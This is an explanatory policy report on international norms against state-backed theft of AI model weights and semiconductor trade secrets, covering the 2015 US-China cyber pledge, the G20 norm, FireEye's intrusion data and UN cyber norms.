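# International norms against state-backed theft of AI model weights and semiconductor intellectual property

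## What is being stolen, and what a norm between states can do

Governments spy on foreign companies as well as foreign governments, and some pass what they find to domestic companies. In September 2015 the United States and China promised each other not to conduct or knowingly support cyber theft of intellectual property for commercial advantage, and that November the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, adopted the same commitment. Such a commitment is a norm, a shared expectation about how states should behave, usually without legal force. The commitment does not mention artificial intelligence or semiconductors. Trained AI models and the know-how behind advanced chips have since become priority targets for intelligence services, and it is unclear how far a promise written for ordinary business secrets covers them, or what would make rival states keep it.

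### Model weights

The AI models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude are neural networks, which are very large arrangements of simple calculating units joined by connections, each with a numerical strength. During training, data passes through the network layer by layer, and whenever the output is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the strengths to make the next output better (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report*, 2026). The final numbers are the model's weights. They contain whatever the model has learned of grammar, chemistry or programming, and anyone who has the file of weights can run the model.

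The file is large, but it is still a file. Take a model with one trillion parameters (the usual measure of size, for present purposes the same as the number of weights) and one byte of storage for each. That makes 10¹² bytes, or one terabyte, which is 8 × 10¹² bits. Over a line that carries one gigabit per second, the copying time is

8 × 10¹² bits ÷ 10⁹ bits per second = 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours.

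Two bytes per parameter would double the transfer time, and a line ten times as fast would cut the original time to 13 minutes. Real models are about this size. Willison (2025), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K2-Instruct*, put the download of Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model published by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, at 958.52 gigabytes, which would take a little over two hours on the slower line.

Making such a file costs far more than copying it. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. For older models, the US research organisation RAND (2024) cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. According to Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, a chart of estimates from the research group Epoch AI, the most expensive training run now costs roughly ten times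 as much as GPT-4's did.

Training-run figures also leave out most of the spending. Before the final run, a company pays for experiments, artificially generated data and models that it never releases, and a thief who copies the finished file avoids these costs. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing power for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final runs of released models. The paper puts the share for final runs at about 23 per cent at MiniMax and 12 per cent at Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies.

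According to RAND, a thief who has the weights still needs computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, the layout of the network before training. In 2024 the computing power cost an estimated half a US cent or less for about 750 words of text, and a thief might be able to work out the architecture from the structure of the weights. Published models show that little else is needed. In July 2026 Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3, a model of 2.8 trillion parameters. Leung (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI releases full model weights of its Kimi K3* that anyone can download it and run it on their own machines. Those users had no part in training it. Someone with stolen weights could use them in the same way, with the same consequences that Bengio and colleagues describe for openly released weights: the developer cannot recall them or monitor their use, and the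 holder can remove safeguards more easily.

Two things limit the value of stolen weights. First, serving a model to millions of customers takes a large stock of specialised chips, though running it for one agency does not. Second, a model loses value as matching it takes less computing power. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), cites an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a rival could match a given model two years later with an eighth of the computing power. Stealing weights therefore saves a rival time, and saves the most when the model is new.

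### Chip secrets

Semiconductor intellectual property covers chip layouts, design files, manufacturing recipes and the know-how for building and running the equipment. Companies protect most of it as trade secrets. A trade secret is business information that is valuable because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. A patent holder, by contrast, publishes the invention in return for a temporary monopoly. The weights of an unreleased model also fit the definition of a trade secret, so they are legally similar to most semiconductor intellectual property.

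Model weights and semiconductor intellectual property differ in how easily a thief can use them. A stolen chip layout shows where the transistors and wires go. To make chips from it, the thief needs a factory that can print features as small as the layout's, machines that few suppliers make, very pure materials, and engineers who can adjust a long sequence of steps until enough of the chips on each wafer work. A manufacturing recipe tuned to one factory's machines rarely works unchanged on another's.

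AI companies face a similar problem, because their methods for training models are also worth stealing. A weight file, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write, gives an adversary "immediate, deployable capability", whereas a stolen training recipe is useful only to those with the computing power, data and engineers to carry it out. These resources can be expensive. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported $5.6 million in computing costs for the final training run of its model DeepSeek-V3, excluding earlier research, while outside analysts put its total spending on servers at around $1.6 billion.

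A stolen recipe can be worth as much as a stolen model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method for improving a model by training it on people's ratings of its answers. Someone who stole the method before its publication would not have gained a model, but could have improved every later model they trained. They also point out that a thief may use a recipe to close one particular gap, or sell it to someone who can use it if the thief cannot. Similarly, a chip manufacturing recipe is worth most to a company that already runs factories and is stuck on one step, usually a competitor somewhat behind the victim.

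After a chip recipe is stolen, a government can still try to keep the thief from getting the machines needed to use it. Someone who steals a weight file needs only chips to run it, and a single agency needs far fewer of those than the developer needed for training. Preventing theft, including through agreements between states, therefore matters more for weights.

### How the secrets leave

**Intrusion.** Hackers enter a company's network and copy what they find. RAND noted that the size of a weight file makes unauthorised copying easier to spot or stop, which is not true of a short design document. But security reviews found that the defences of OpenAI and Anthropic would stop criminals but not skilled government hackers, according to *Financial Times* reporting summarised in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026).

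**Insiders**, including employees, contractors and visitors, can take files or carry knowledge out in their heads. The experts Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted rated this kind of route as highly feasible for attackers at every skill level, since some of the most valuable ideas in AI are short enough to pass on in a casual conversation. In one insider case, a former Google engineer was convicted of stealing AI trade secrets.

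In **distillation**, a company puts a great many questions to a rival's model and trains its own model on the answers. The new model imitates the rival's abilities, but the company never obtains the rival's weights. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of doing this on an industrial scale, "likely with Chinese government awareness" (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026). Awareness is a weaker link to the government than an order or a payment would be.

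### Spying for the state and spying for companies

In espionage for state purposes, a government gathers information for its own decisions about defence, diplomacy or internal security. Nearly all capable governments do this, and few would sign an agreement to stop. The 2015 pledge forbids only economic cyber espionage, which is hacking by or for a state to obtain business secrets for the benefit of companies. The two differ in purpose. An intelligence service that breaks into a private aircraft maker to learn the range of a fighter has not broken the pledge, but it would break the pledge if it took the same documents to help a domestic aircraft maker win orders.

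The distinction works tolerably well for a fighter jet or a price list, but badly for a general-purpose AI model, which is dual-use, meaning that it has both civilian and military applications. Suppose a military intelligence service copies a weight file and uses the model to sort intercepted messages. That is espionage for state purposes. A year later, it lends the file to a national technology company, which builds a commercial product on it. Whether the theft broke the pledge depends on what the service intended when it copied the file, which nobody outside the service could have observed.

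This argument is harder to make about a chip recipe. To use the recipe, a state must normally give it to a manufacturer, which gains a competitive advantage whatever the state's other aims. An intelligence agency with its own data centre can use a weight file without involving any company. The test of commercial intent is therefore easier to apply to chip secrets than to weights, although a government could still say that it wanted the chips for its weapons.

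Victims also weaken their own case. The more firmly a government describes its companies' models as strategic assets, the more plausibly a rival can reply that it took them for reasons of state. A US national security memorandum of October 2024, for example, made protecting American AI from foreign intelligence a "top-tier intelligence priority". *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026) cites the memorandum and warns that such a public declaration also advertises how valuable and how exposed the models are.

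### Norms, treaties and criminal laws

A treaty is a written agreement under international law and binds the states that consent to it. A state that breaks a treaty acts unlawfully, even if no court can order a remedy. A norm creates an expectation and leaves enforcement to politics. Governments often prefer norms because they can agree on them quickly, without ratification by a parliament or a decision on how to check compliance.

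Domestic criminal law applies to people and companies rather than states, and it can cover thefts that the norm does not. The US Economic Espionage Act of 1996 makes it a crime to steal a trade secret for the benefit of a foreign government, whether or not any company gains. Someone who stole a weight file for purely military use could therefore go to prison in the United States, even though the theft would not break the 2015 pledge. But prosecutors can seldom bring an officer working from another country to trial.

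Rival states will be tempted to break a norm that requires them to give something up. To bind them anyway, the norm needs agreed wording, a way to detect breaches, and consequences for breaking it.

A norm's wording has to settle which acts count as theft. Weights probably fall under "trade secrets" without any new language, as long as their owners keep them secret. Deciding which methods of taking them count is harder. The 2015 pledge concerns cyber theft, which plainly includes intrusion. The term may or may not cover an employee who walks out with a drive, and it does not obviously cover a customer who pays for a model's answers and trains another model on them. As long as the commercial-intent clause stays in, each side can accept the text while classifying its own operations as state espionage.

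Detection is difficult because copying leaves the original in place, so a company may not know that it has lost anything. Once it does know, somebody has to attribute the theft, which means establishing and saying publicly who carried it out and for which state. Gekker and colleagues judge that the US government generally succeeds in tracing major cyber operations to their source but has more trouble offering proof that others will believe, partly because the accused can deny it. Copying can be easier to prove for weights than for recipes. Two companies can arrive at the same manufacturing step or training method independently, but two separate training runs will not produce the same trillion numbers, so an identical file would be close to proof of copying. However, a thief can keep the model out of sight on government computers or alter it before releasing it. Bengio and colleagues report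 that techniques can identify models in use and trace how one descends from another, but that some modifications defeat the identification.

Gekker and colleagues find that the United States has not said what it would do if a state stole a model. Because leading models are privately owned, it is also unclear whether Washington would treat such a theft as an attack on the country or as a company's loss. Adversaries may reasonably conclude that the risk is acceptable. The experts placed a national deterrence strategy among the ten most important priorities in AI security, with sanctions and diplomatic consequences as possible responses. They did not want a fixed public list of penalties, because a government that names an exact response must carry it out or lose credibility, even when the evidence is disputed.

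A penalty also has to outweigh what each side gives up by agreeing not to steal models. The country with the best models gives up little, but the country behind it gives up a shortcut worth billions of dollars, and will need either something in return or good reason to fear being caught.

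## The 2015 pledge between the United States and China, and its adoption by the G20

### How the pledge came about

In February 2013 Mandiant, an American security company, published a report that traced years of hacking against companies to Unit 61398 of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), the Chinese military. US officials had long suspected this and could now argue it in public. Within months Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), leaked documents on America's own hacking. According to *Redline Drawn* (2016), a study by FireEye, which had since bought Mandiant, the leaks weakened whatever leverage Washington had just as President Barack Obama was preparing to raise the thefts with China's president, Xi Jinping.

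On 19 May 2014 the US government brought its first criminal charges against known state actors for hacking. A grand jury in Pennsylvania indicted five officers of Unit 61398 on 31 counts. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Five Chinese Military Hackers for Cyber Espionage Against U.S. Corporations* names six victims, five companies and a trade union, and links each to a business deal or trade dispute with China. In 2010 Westinghouse was building four nuclear power plants in China and negotiating with a Chinese state-owned company over the transfer of technology. Prosecutors alleged that one of the officers stole the designs for the plants' pipes and pipe supports during those talks. They also alleged that the unit had assigned another officer to work for a state-owned company, where he built a "secret" database of intelligence on the iron and steel industries. No court has tested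 these allegations, but they show that evidence of a commercial motive can include a theft's timing during a negotiation and the existence of a Chinese company that could use the files.

China summoned the US ambassador and suspended cooperation on cyber issues (Tandon, 2014, *US files first charges on hacking, infuriating China*). President Obama added a second threat in April 2015, when he gave the Treasury power to freeze the assets of foreign hackers, including those who steal trade secrets for commercial advantage. The Treasury had not used this power before Xi's state visit to Washington that September, but press leaks in the preceding weeks suggested that it soon might.

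On 16 September 2015, Obama called the alleged thefts "an act of aggression that has to stop" and said he was ready to take countermeasures, according to *U.S.-China Cyber Agreement*, a briefing for the US Congress (Rollins, Lawrence and colleagues, 2015). On 22 September, Xi declared in Seattle that the Chinese government would not engage in commercial theft or encourage it. The two presidents announced the pledge at the White House on 25 September. Obama said there that the two sides had made progress before the visit and settled the terms during that day's meetings (American Presidency Project, *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China*, 2015).

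News reports at the time also said that China had arrested a handful of hackers at American request before Xi left home. Segal notes in *The Top Five Cyber Policy Developments of 2015* that China did not publicise the arrests and the US government did not confirm them. Outside experts thought the hackers had supplied the PLA with malicious software rather than being its own operators. Segal judged that the threat of sanctions seemed to have worked, but he left open whether China had changed its policy or only wanted to save a summit that mattered to Xi at home.

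### What the words cover

Each government published the pledge in its own list of outcomes from the visit. According to the White House's *FACT SHEET* (2015), neither government will "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property". Intellectual property includes trade secrets and confidential business information, and the pledge applies only to theft "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors".

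In Xi's spoken version, as the interpreter rendered it, he promised that neither government would engage in or knowingly support online theft of intellectual property, but he did not mention commercial advantage. Lawfare, a website on national security law, cautioned that the English might not match his Chinese. The written record removes most of the doubt, since the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome list of President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States* (2015) has the same wording as the American document, including the commercial-intent clause.

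The pledge not to "conduct or knowingly support" theft binds governments. It covers an intelligence service that breaks into a company and a ministry that pays a contractor to do so, but not private hackers whom a government tolerates or a state-owned company that buys stolen files from a criminal without official help. Obama told reporters that Xi had said he could not guarantee the behaviour of 1.3 billion people. Obama said he accepted this because he could not vouch for every American either.

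The word "knowingly" narrows the promise further. An accuser has to show that officials helped the thief and knew about the theft, so an official who pays for results without asking about methods has a defence. *Careful what you wish for*, a 2018 analysis from the Washington think tank CNAS, suggests that the word may have encouraged Chinese hackers to work in ways that their government could more plausibly deny.

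Another part of the agreement partly closes this gap. Each side promised to cooperate, as far as its own laws allow, with the other's requests to investigate cybercrime, collect electronic evidence and curb malicious activity coming from its territory. A government that receives such a request can no longer claim to be unaware of the hackers. But it is only obliged to respond, and it can cite its own laws as a reason to do little.

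The phrase "cyber-enabled" appears to leave out theft by insiders who never break into a network. A second promise, made the same day and not limited to any method, largely covers such theft. In the White House's *FACT SHEET* (2015) on economic relations, the two governments declare that no state should carry out or knowingly back the "misappropriation of intellectual property" to give its companies an advantage. In the next sentence they go further, declaring that states and companies should not use "illegal methods" to exploit technology for commercial gain. The Chinese list contains both sentences.

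A state that recruits an insider at a chip company to help a domestic manufacturer acts against what both governments affirmed in 2015, even if no hacking is involved. This economic promise has received far less attention than the cyber pledge, perhaps because its language is weaker. The two countries agreed in the cyber pledge on what their governments "will" not do, but in the economic document they affirmed only what states in general "should not" do.

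Rollins and colleagues saw the commercial-intent clause as the new element because China appeared to accept for the first time the line that the United States draws between hacking for national security and hacking for commercial benefit. However, Burke (2021) points out in *The Obama-Xi Summit and the Prospects for a Global Norm* that neither leader said where that line runs.

The case of Su Bin, a Chinese businessman whom US prosecutors charged in August 2014, shows the difficulty. He later pleaded guilty in a scheme to steal technology related to the C-17 military transport aircraft and the F-22 and F-35 fighters. Such files can help an air force plan against those aircraft or help a manufacturer build its own. In China the state owns the manufacturer, so it is hard even to say whether the air force or the manufacturer received them. FireEye had the same problem with stolen navigation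 technology and concluded that nobody can classify such a theft with confidence "without visibility into the data's end use", information that the accused government holds.

If a foreign intelligence service copied an AI developer's weights, the developer would have no obvious corporate beneficiary to name, whereas Westinghouse could point to a state-owned company it was negotiating with that needed its pipe designs.

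### The dialogue and the hotline

Alongside the pledge, the two countries agreed to hold a dialogue between ministers. The Attorney General and the Secretary of Homeland Security would lead the US side, with the FBI and the intelligence agencies taking part. China would appoint an official of ministerial rank and include the Ministry of Public Security (its police), the Ministry of State Security (its main civilian intelligence service), the Ministry of Justice and the internet regulator. The two sides would meet before the end of 2015 and twice a year after that. A separate group of senior experts would discuss rules for state behaviour in cyberspace.

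The ministers' main task was to review how promptly and how well each side answered the other's requests for help dealing with malicious cyber activity. If a problem arose with a request, officials could use a new hotline to escalate it.

The agreement's process for requesting help suited ordinary cybercrime better than theft by a state. An American investigator could ask the Chinese police to seize a criminal's server, but if the evidence pointed to a government office, the request would go to the government under suspicion. The agreement provided no neutral body to examine evidence and no penalty for a breach. The list of Chinese participants also omitted the PLA, although the only Chinese officials whom the United States had charged with commercial hacking were PLA officers. Rollins and colleagues report that some observers worried the agreement might not reflect the PLA's intentions.

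The early meetings nevertheless produced some results. At the first, in Washington in December 2015, the two sides agreed on guidelines for requesting assistance, planned joint exercises for the following spring and promised to define procedures for the hotline. The US Secretary of Homeland Security withdrew from the second, in June 2016, because of a mass shooting in Orlando, but China still sent senior officials, which an American official took as a good sign.

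### From a bilateral promise to a G20 norm

Britain reached a similar agreement with China in October 2015. Segal cites a report that Germany would sign a deal in 2016, while World Politics Review's *Expanding International Norms After the U.S.-China Cybertheft Agreement* counts Germany among the countries that quickly reached one. Australia obtained a similar commitment from China in April 2017.

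The largest step came in November 2015, when the G20 leaders adopted a set of norms at their meeting in Antalya, Turkey. Washington Examiner's *G20 leaders get tough on cyber espionage* quotes Obama as saying that the United States had drafted them. Burke argues that the bilateral deal had to come first. By some estimates China accounted for more than half of the world's state-sponsored economic espionage, so a rule without China would not have covered most of it, and Chinese consent was easier to win in direct talks than in negotiations among all the G20 members. Once the two largest economies had agreed on the wording, the other members had little reason to refuse.

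The G20 leaders copied that sentence with a few changes. The table sets their version beside the two promises of September 2015.

| | 2015 pledge | Economic promise of the same day | G20 norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct | The US and Chinese governments | States in general | Every country |
| Strength | "will" not | "should not" | "should" not |
| Link to the state | Conduct or knowingly support | Conduct or knowingly support | Conduct or support |
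| Method | Cyber-enabled theft | Misappropriation by any method | Theft using information and communications technology |
| Intent | Advantage for companies or commercial sectors | Advantage for the state's own companies or commercial sectors | Advantage for companies or commercial sectors |
| Follow-up | Ministerial dialogue and hotline | None specified | None specified |

The G20 norm omits "knowingly", which makes it stricter on paper than the US-China pledge. A government could not defend itself merely by pointing out that it had not knowingly supported the theft. The practical difference may be small, though, because "support" usually implies some knowledge.

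The wording also does not limit who the victim can be. A G20 government that hacked a chip company in Taiwan to benefit its own manufacturers would violate the norm, even though Taiwan has no seat in the G20. Countries outside the group, such as Iran and North Korea, made no promise at Antalya, although the leaders said that "no country" should steal in this way.

The G20 leaders put the norm in a paragraph that also calls on states to respect privacy in digital communications. World Politics Review reads this addition as a rebuke to both American and Chinese spying. It suggests that some governments were willing to endorse Washington's rule on commercial theft but did not want to appear to approve of the spying that the rule did not cover.

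### FireEye's count of intrusions

The best public evidence on whether the pledge worked is FireEye's June 2016 study of 72 hacking groups that the company believed operated from China or otherwise supported Chinese state interests. FireEye used data from its breach investigations, customer monitoring service and detection products to count how often these groups had got into a victim's network from outside since early 2013. It found 262 such compromises, including 182 on the networks of US organisations. The other 80 were spread over 25 countries and included a theft from a private conglomerate in China.

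The monthly figures fell from more than 60 in February 2013 to a handful in April 2016, according to *Chinese hacking activity down sharply* (2016), a news report on the study. A Reuters story in Fortune, *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016), reported a 90 per cent fall in two years.

FireEye's monthly figures show active compromises, so an intrusion that lasted a year presumably appears in twelve of them. If they counted only new break-ins, a few months at the level of February 2013 would have reached the total of 262. The fall could therefore mean that hackers broke in less often or that companies removed them sooner. The figures for the latest months are also likely to be too low, because victims often discover an intrusion long after it begins, and FireEye published the chart in June 2016 with data up to May.

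FireEye could count only the Chinese hacking it detected through its customers and products, so hackers who became better at avoiding detection would have dropped out of the count even if they carried on. The figures also combine public bodies with private companies and do not separate commercial theft from spying for the state, which the pledge does not prohibit.

Despite these reservations, a fall of this size is hard to dismiss, and other companies saw part of the same change. The American security company CrowdStrike and the Russian company Kaspersky both reported more Chinese spying on Russian targets and on targets elsewhere in Asia. A shift from American companies to foreign governments and armies is roughly what one would expect from the pledge.

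The change was incomplete. Between September 2015 and June 2016, FireEye saw 13 of the groups break into corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan. In April and May 2016, three groups entered the networks of four companies that make semiconductors or the chemical components for them. FireEye saw no data leave in those four cases, but one of the groups had broken into a chip company in 2012 and targeted a key researcher's workstation. These cases do not prove a breach of the pledge, because a break-in is not itself theft, but they do show that hackers kept or sought access to the companies whose secrets would be most useful to a chip industry.

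### Why the intrusions fell

FireEye found that the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the two presidents met, which is the main reason to doubt that the pledge caused it. A further drop came in the months before Xi's visit, but FireEye thought China might have arranged it to avoid bad publicity during the summit.

American pressure is one possible earlier cause of the decline, which began soon after the indictment of May 2014. Kevin Mandia, who founded Mandiant and was head of FireEye by 2016, credited embarrassment over Mandiant's 2013 report, the indictment, and the threat of sanctions. He had an interest in crediting his own company's report. If he was right, the pledge was more a result of the same pressure than a cause of the restraint.

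Domestic changes in China are another possible explanation. From late 2012, Xi pursued an anti-corruption campaign whose targets included officials and officers who used state resources for their own ends. He also brought the military's scattered hacking units under tighter control, and at the end of 2015 he placed cyber operations under a new branch, the Strategic Support Force. Officers who had been stealing for companies on the side would have lost much of their freedom to do so, regardless of US threats. Burke mentions the related suspicion that Xi accepted the pledge because it helped him with reforms he already wanted, in which case he would have given up very little by accepting it.

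Much of the theft may also have continued under a different agency. Segal cites unnamed officials who told the *Washington Post* that the indictment had pushed much of the work from the PLA to the Ministry of State Security. If this civilian service hacked less often and hid better, FireEye's chart would have shown the same decline. Segal adds that security companies reported new attacks on pharmaceutical companies three weeks after the pledge, and that the head of US counterintelligence, Bill Evanina, had "no indication" from American business that anything had changed.

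FireEye found that the 72 groups did not change their behaviour together, which counts against the idea that a single order from the top ended the hacking. One group stopped attacking organisations in the United States but went on using American servers to attack others. Another attacked chemical companies in Germany, Japan and the United States from mid-2014 to June 2016 without changing its tools. FireEye doubted that the state directed all the groups to the same degree, so even if an order was given, it could have reached only some of them.

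The evidence fits a combination of pressure and reorganisation better than the pledge alone. The pledge was still useful because it gave China a way to claim credit for restraint and gave the United States a standard to cite if the theft returned. The standard seemed to hold for a while. In April 2018 the CNAS analysis still found fairly limited evidence of Chinese intrusions since 2015 that plainly broke the pledge's terms, although it attributed this partly to the latitude those terms allowed.

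### The American findings of 2018

In March 2018 the US Trade Representative published the results of an investigation into Chinese technology practices. According to Asia Times, the investigation found that the Chinese government had conducted and supported intrusions into American commercial networks for over a decade. President Donald Trump relied on the findings when he ordered action on tariffs.

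A finding that covers more than ten years does not establish what happened after September 2015. In his memorandum in the Federal Register (2018), Trump used the present tense, and so alleged continuing theft, but he said that the intrusions serve China's "military modernization" as well as its economic development. An intrusion for military purposes does not breach the pledge, so the American accusation mixed conduct that China had promised to stop with conduct that neither country had agreed to stop.

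The State Department was more cautious. In a statement quoted by Inside Cybersecurity, it cited the trade investigation and said that the United States was "closely monitoring" China's adherence to the 2015 commitments, but it did not say that China had broken them.

In November 2018 an update from the Trade Representative concluded that China "fundamentally has not altered" its practices and that state-backed attacks on American companies were growing in intensity and sophistication, according to IndustryWeek's *US Accuses China of Continuing IP Theft*. The update appeared shortly before a G20 summit in Buenos Aires, apparently to help officials who wanted a tougher line on trade. The timing made it easier for Beijing to treat the accusation as a bargaining tactic, though it does not make the accusation false. China denied the charges, as it had denied Mandiant's in 2013, when a foreign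 ministry spokesperson called American claims "groundless accusations and speculations".

Burke lists several possible reasons for the breakdown. China may never have meant to keep the promise for long. Xi may have seen it as a personal understanding with Obama that ended when Trump took office. Or Chinese officials may have believed they were keeping it, because they regarded the theft of dual-use technology as a matter of national security. Clearer wording would help only if this last explanation is true. If China never intended to comply, it would need a reason to fear the consequences of breaking the promise.

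### Whether the distinction favours the United States

Critics of the commercial-intent clause object that it forbids the kind of spying that benefits China most and permits the kind the United States does best. In 2015, American companies led in most advanced industries and had much less to gain from stolen designs than Chinese companies, which were catching up. Xi said at the news conference that the United States was the strongest country in cyberspace.

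The best examples for this objection came from Snowden's documents. In September 2013 the Brazilian television programme *Fantástico* used them to report that the NSA had targeted the network of Petrobras, Brazil's state-controlled oil company. In March 2014 the *New York Times* and *Der Spiegel* reported that the agency had broken into the servers of Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment. The NSA was looking for links between Huawei and the PLA, and for ways to spy on foreign customers through the equipment they bought. According to *Der Spiegel*, it also obtained the source code of Huawei products. Source code is as clearly a trade secret as anything in the Pennsylvania indictment. That indictment came two months after the Huawei reports, and China's state-run *Global Times* accused the United States of "hypocrisy and arrogance".

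The American reply depends on how the information is later used. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Attorney General Eric Holder Speaks at the Press Conference Announcing U.S. Charges*, Holder repeated Obama's assurance that the United States does not collect intelligence to give its companies a competitive advantage. The reports on Petrobras and Huawei did not show the NSA passing secrets to an American oil company or a rival equipment maker. Prosecutors in Pennsylvania, by contrast, alleged that a PLA officer had worked directly for a state-owned steel company.

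The United States also applied the distinction when it was the victim. In 2015 officials disclosed that hackers, reportedly from China, had stolen data on some 22 million people from the Office of Personnel Management, which keeps federal employees' records. The Obama administration treated the theft as ordinary political espionage, and James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, said he had to "kind of salute" the hackers for it.

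The reply is consistent, but outsiders cannot verify it. Huawei could see that someone had entered its servers but could not tell who later read the source code. A government can also help its industries without giving them any files, for instance by using what it learns about a foreign company in trade talks or export controls. The United States asks China to accept its assurances on these points, and any Chinese assurance about a stolen American model would deserve the same scepticism.

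The rule still has value for China. The G20 text protects Huawei's source code from commercial theft as fully as it protects Westinghouse's designs, and this protection becomes more valuable as Chinese companies acquire more secrets. The greater strain on the rule has come from Washington's own change of language. Burke observes that during Trump's first term, American officials began to treat economic security as part of national security. A Chinese official who adopts that definition can describe almost any theft for a domestic chip company as national defence, and the commercial-intent clause contains no agreed definition that the United States could use to rebut the claim.

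## United Nations rules for state conduct in cyberspace, and trade law

Three months before Obama and Xi announced their pledge, experts from 20 governments, including those of the United States, China and Russia, agreed on a broader set of eleven voluntary norms for state conduct online, published in the United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015). According to Kastelic's *Rules, norms and principles of responsible State behaviour* (2026), the UN General Assembly welcomed the report without a vote later that year and called on all member states to follow it. The norms therefore address far more countries than the G20 norm, but none mentions intellectual property, trade secrets or espionage.

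### The eleven norms

| Norm | What states should do |
|---|---|
| a | Cooperate to make the use of digital technology more stable and secure |
| b | Consider all relevant information after an incident, including how hard attribution is |
| c | Not knowingly let anyone use their territory for internationally wrongful acts |
| d | Help each other to prosecute criminal and terrorist use of digital technology |
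| e | Respect human rights online, including privacy and free expression |
| f | Not conduct or knowingly support activity that breaches their international obligations and intentionally damages critical infrastructure or impairs its services to the public |
| g | Protect their own critical infrastructure |
| h | Respond to appropriate requests for help when another state's critical infrastructure is under attack, and to requests to curb such attacks from their own territory |
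| i | Take reasonable steps to keep supply chains sound, and seek to prevent the spread of malicious tools and hidden functions |
| j | Encourage people to report security flaws, and share the remedies |
| k | Not harm other states' computer emergency teams or misuse their own |

The report also states that the norms are not meant to restrict anything that international law otherwise allows. In 2021 another expert group reaffirmed the norms and this limit on their scope, and wrote guidance on each norm. Most governments hold that international law allows peacetime spying, so a state can accept all eleven norms and continue to steal trade secrets.

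Norm (c), on territory, looks like the most useful one for a victim. If hackers in one country copy files from an AI company in another, the victim's government can notify the first country and expect it to act. According to the guidance in United Nations (2021), the notified state should acknowledge the notice and take reasonable steps within its means, but it need not monitor everything on its networks, and an attack from its territory does not by itself make it responsible. However, the norm covers only "internationally wrongful acts", which are acts that breach an obligation a state owes under international law. If copying a company's files breaches no such obligation, a government can ignore the notice without departing from the norm.

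Norm (i), on supply chains, protects the buyers of technology more than its makers. A state that hid a backdoor in a chip or in chip-design software would act against the norm, whatever it planned to do with the access. The norm could therefore cover theft in which a spy service tampers with a supplier's product to get into customers' networks, but it does not cover an ordinary break-in at a chip company. The 2021 guidance on this norm also recommends that governments consider how all states can "compete and innovate on an equal footing", a phrase that China could quote against American export controls on chips.

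### AI laboratories and chip factories as critical infrastructure

Norm (f), which covers critical infrastructure, contains the list's firmest prohibition. The 2021 guidance gives examples such as energy, water, finance and telecommunications, but each government decides which infrastructure is critical, so the United States could designate an AI laboratory or a chip factory.

Some states already use the term "critical infrastructure" broadly enough that it could cover chip factories or AI infrastructure. In the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026), an automatic transcript of a July 2026 meeting, South Africa describes its law as covering infrastructure vital to the economy, national security, public safety and essential services. A large chip factory could meet that test in a country that depends on one. Another United Nations transcript from the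 same session shows that Iran accused the United States and Israel of attacking its critical digital infrastructure, in which it included AI infrastructure and privately owned electronics plants.

Designation would still not bring theft under norm (f), because the norm requires damage or an impaired public service as well as a breach of international law. Malicious software that halted a chip factory would cause damage, but copying a manufacturing recipe or a weight file leaves the factory or laboratory working as before. Iran's complaint about the plants concerned combined cyber and military attacks, not copying.

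A designated laboratory would gain more from norm (h), which requires neither damage nor a breach of international law. It asks states to respond to another state's request to curb "malicious" activity aimed at critical infrastructure, and an intrusion to copy weights arguably fits that description. However, the 2021 guidance does not expect the state receiving the request to achieve any particular result. As with the procedure in the 2015 pledge, the request may also go to the government that ordered the intrusion.

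### The UN talks since 2021

The 2015 report allowed for further norms, and governments have argued ever since about whether to write any. From 2021 to 2025 they debated this in a working group open to all UN members, where Kastelic counts more than 800 statements on rules and norms. Most of the governments that spoke on the question in 2023, including the United States, Britain and Japan, thought the existing norms sufficient and wanted states to carry them out. Russia, Cuba, Iran and a few others considered voluntary norms too weak and supported a binding treaty. When the chair invited proposals for new norms in 2024, some replies concerned AI, but no proposal won consensus.

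The United Nations' *Final report of the open-ended working group* (2025) treats AI mainly as a tool for attackers, who can use it to write malicious software or produce deepfakes. In one sentence that comes closer to the theft of models, states "underscored the need to ensure the safety and security of AI systems" and of the data used to train them, but that sentence includes no call for any state to refrain from anything. The report does not mention intellectual property, trade secrets or espionage.

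*AI In Cyber And The UN's Role In Competitive Global Disorder* reports that the European Union and several developing countries proposed giving AI threats priority, while the United States and Israel opposed a detailed treatment because they considered the subject outside the group's mandate. They took the same view of the forum that would replace the group. The United States took this position even though it has perhaps the most valuable models to protect and the group is the only UN body that writes norms on hacking.

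That body is now the Global Mechanism, a permanent forum that decides by consensus. The dispute over new rules has continued there. Digital Watch's *UN kicks off Global Mechanism on ICT security, road ahead murky* reports that, at the organisational session in March 2026, Russia challenged how the chair, Egriselda López of El Salvador, had been nominated. At the first full session, in July, Russia again called for legally binding agreements, according to *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026), an account by the Russian association NAIIS.

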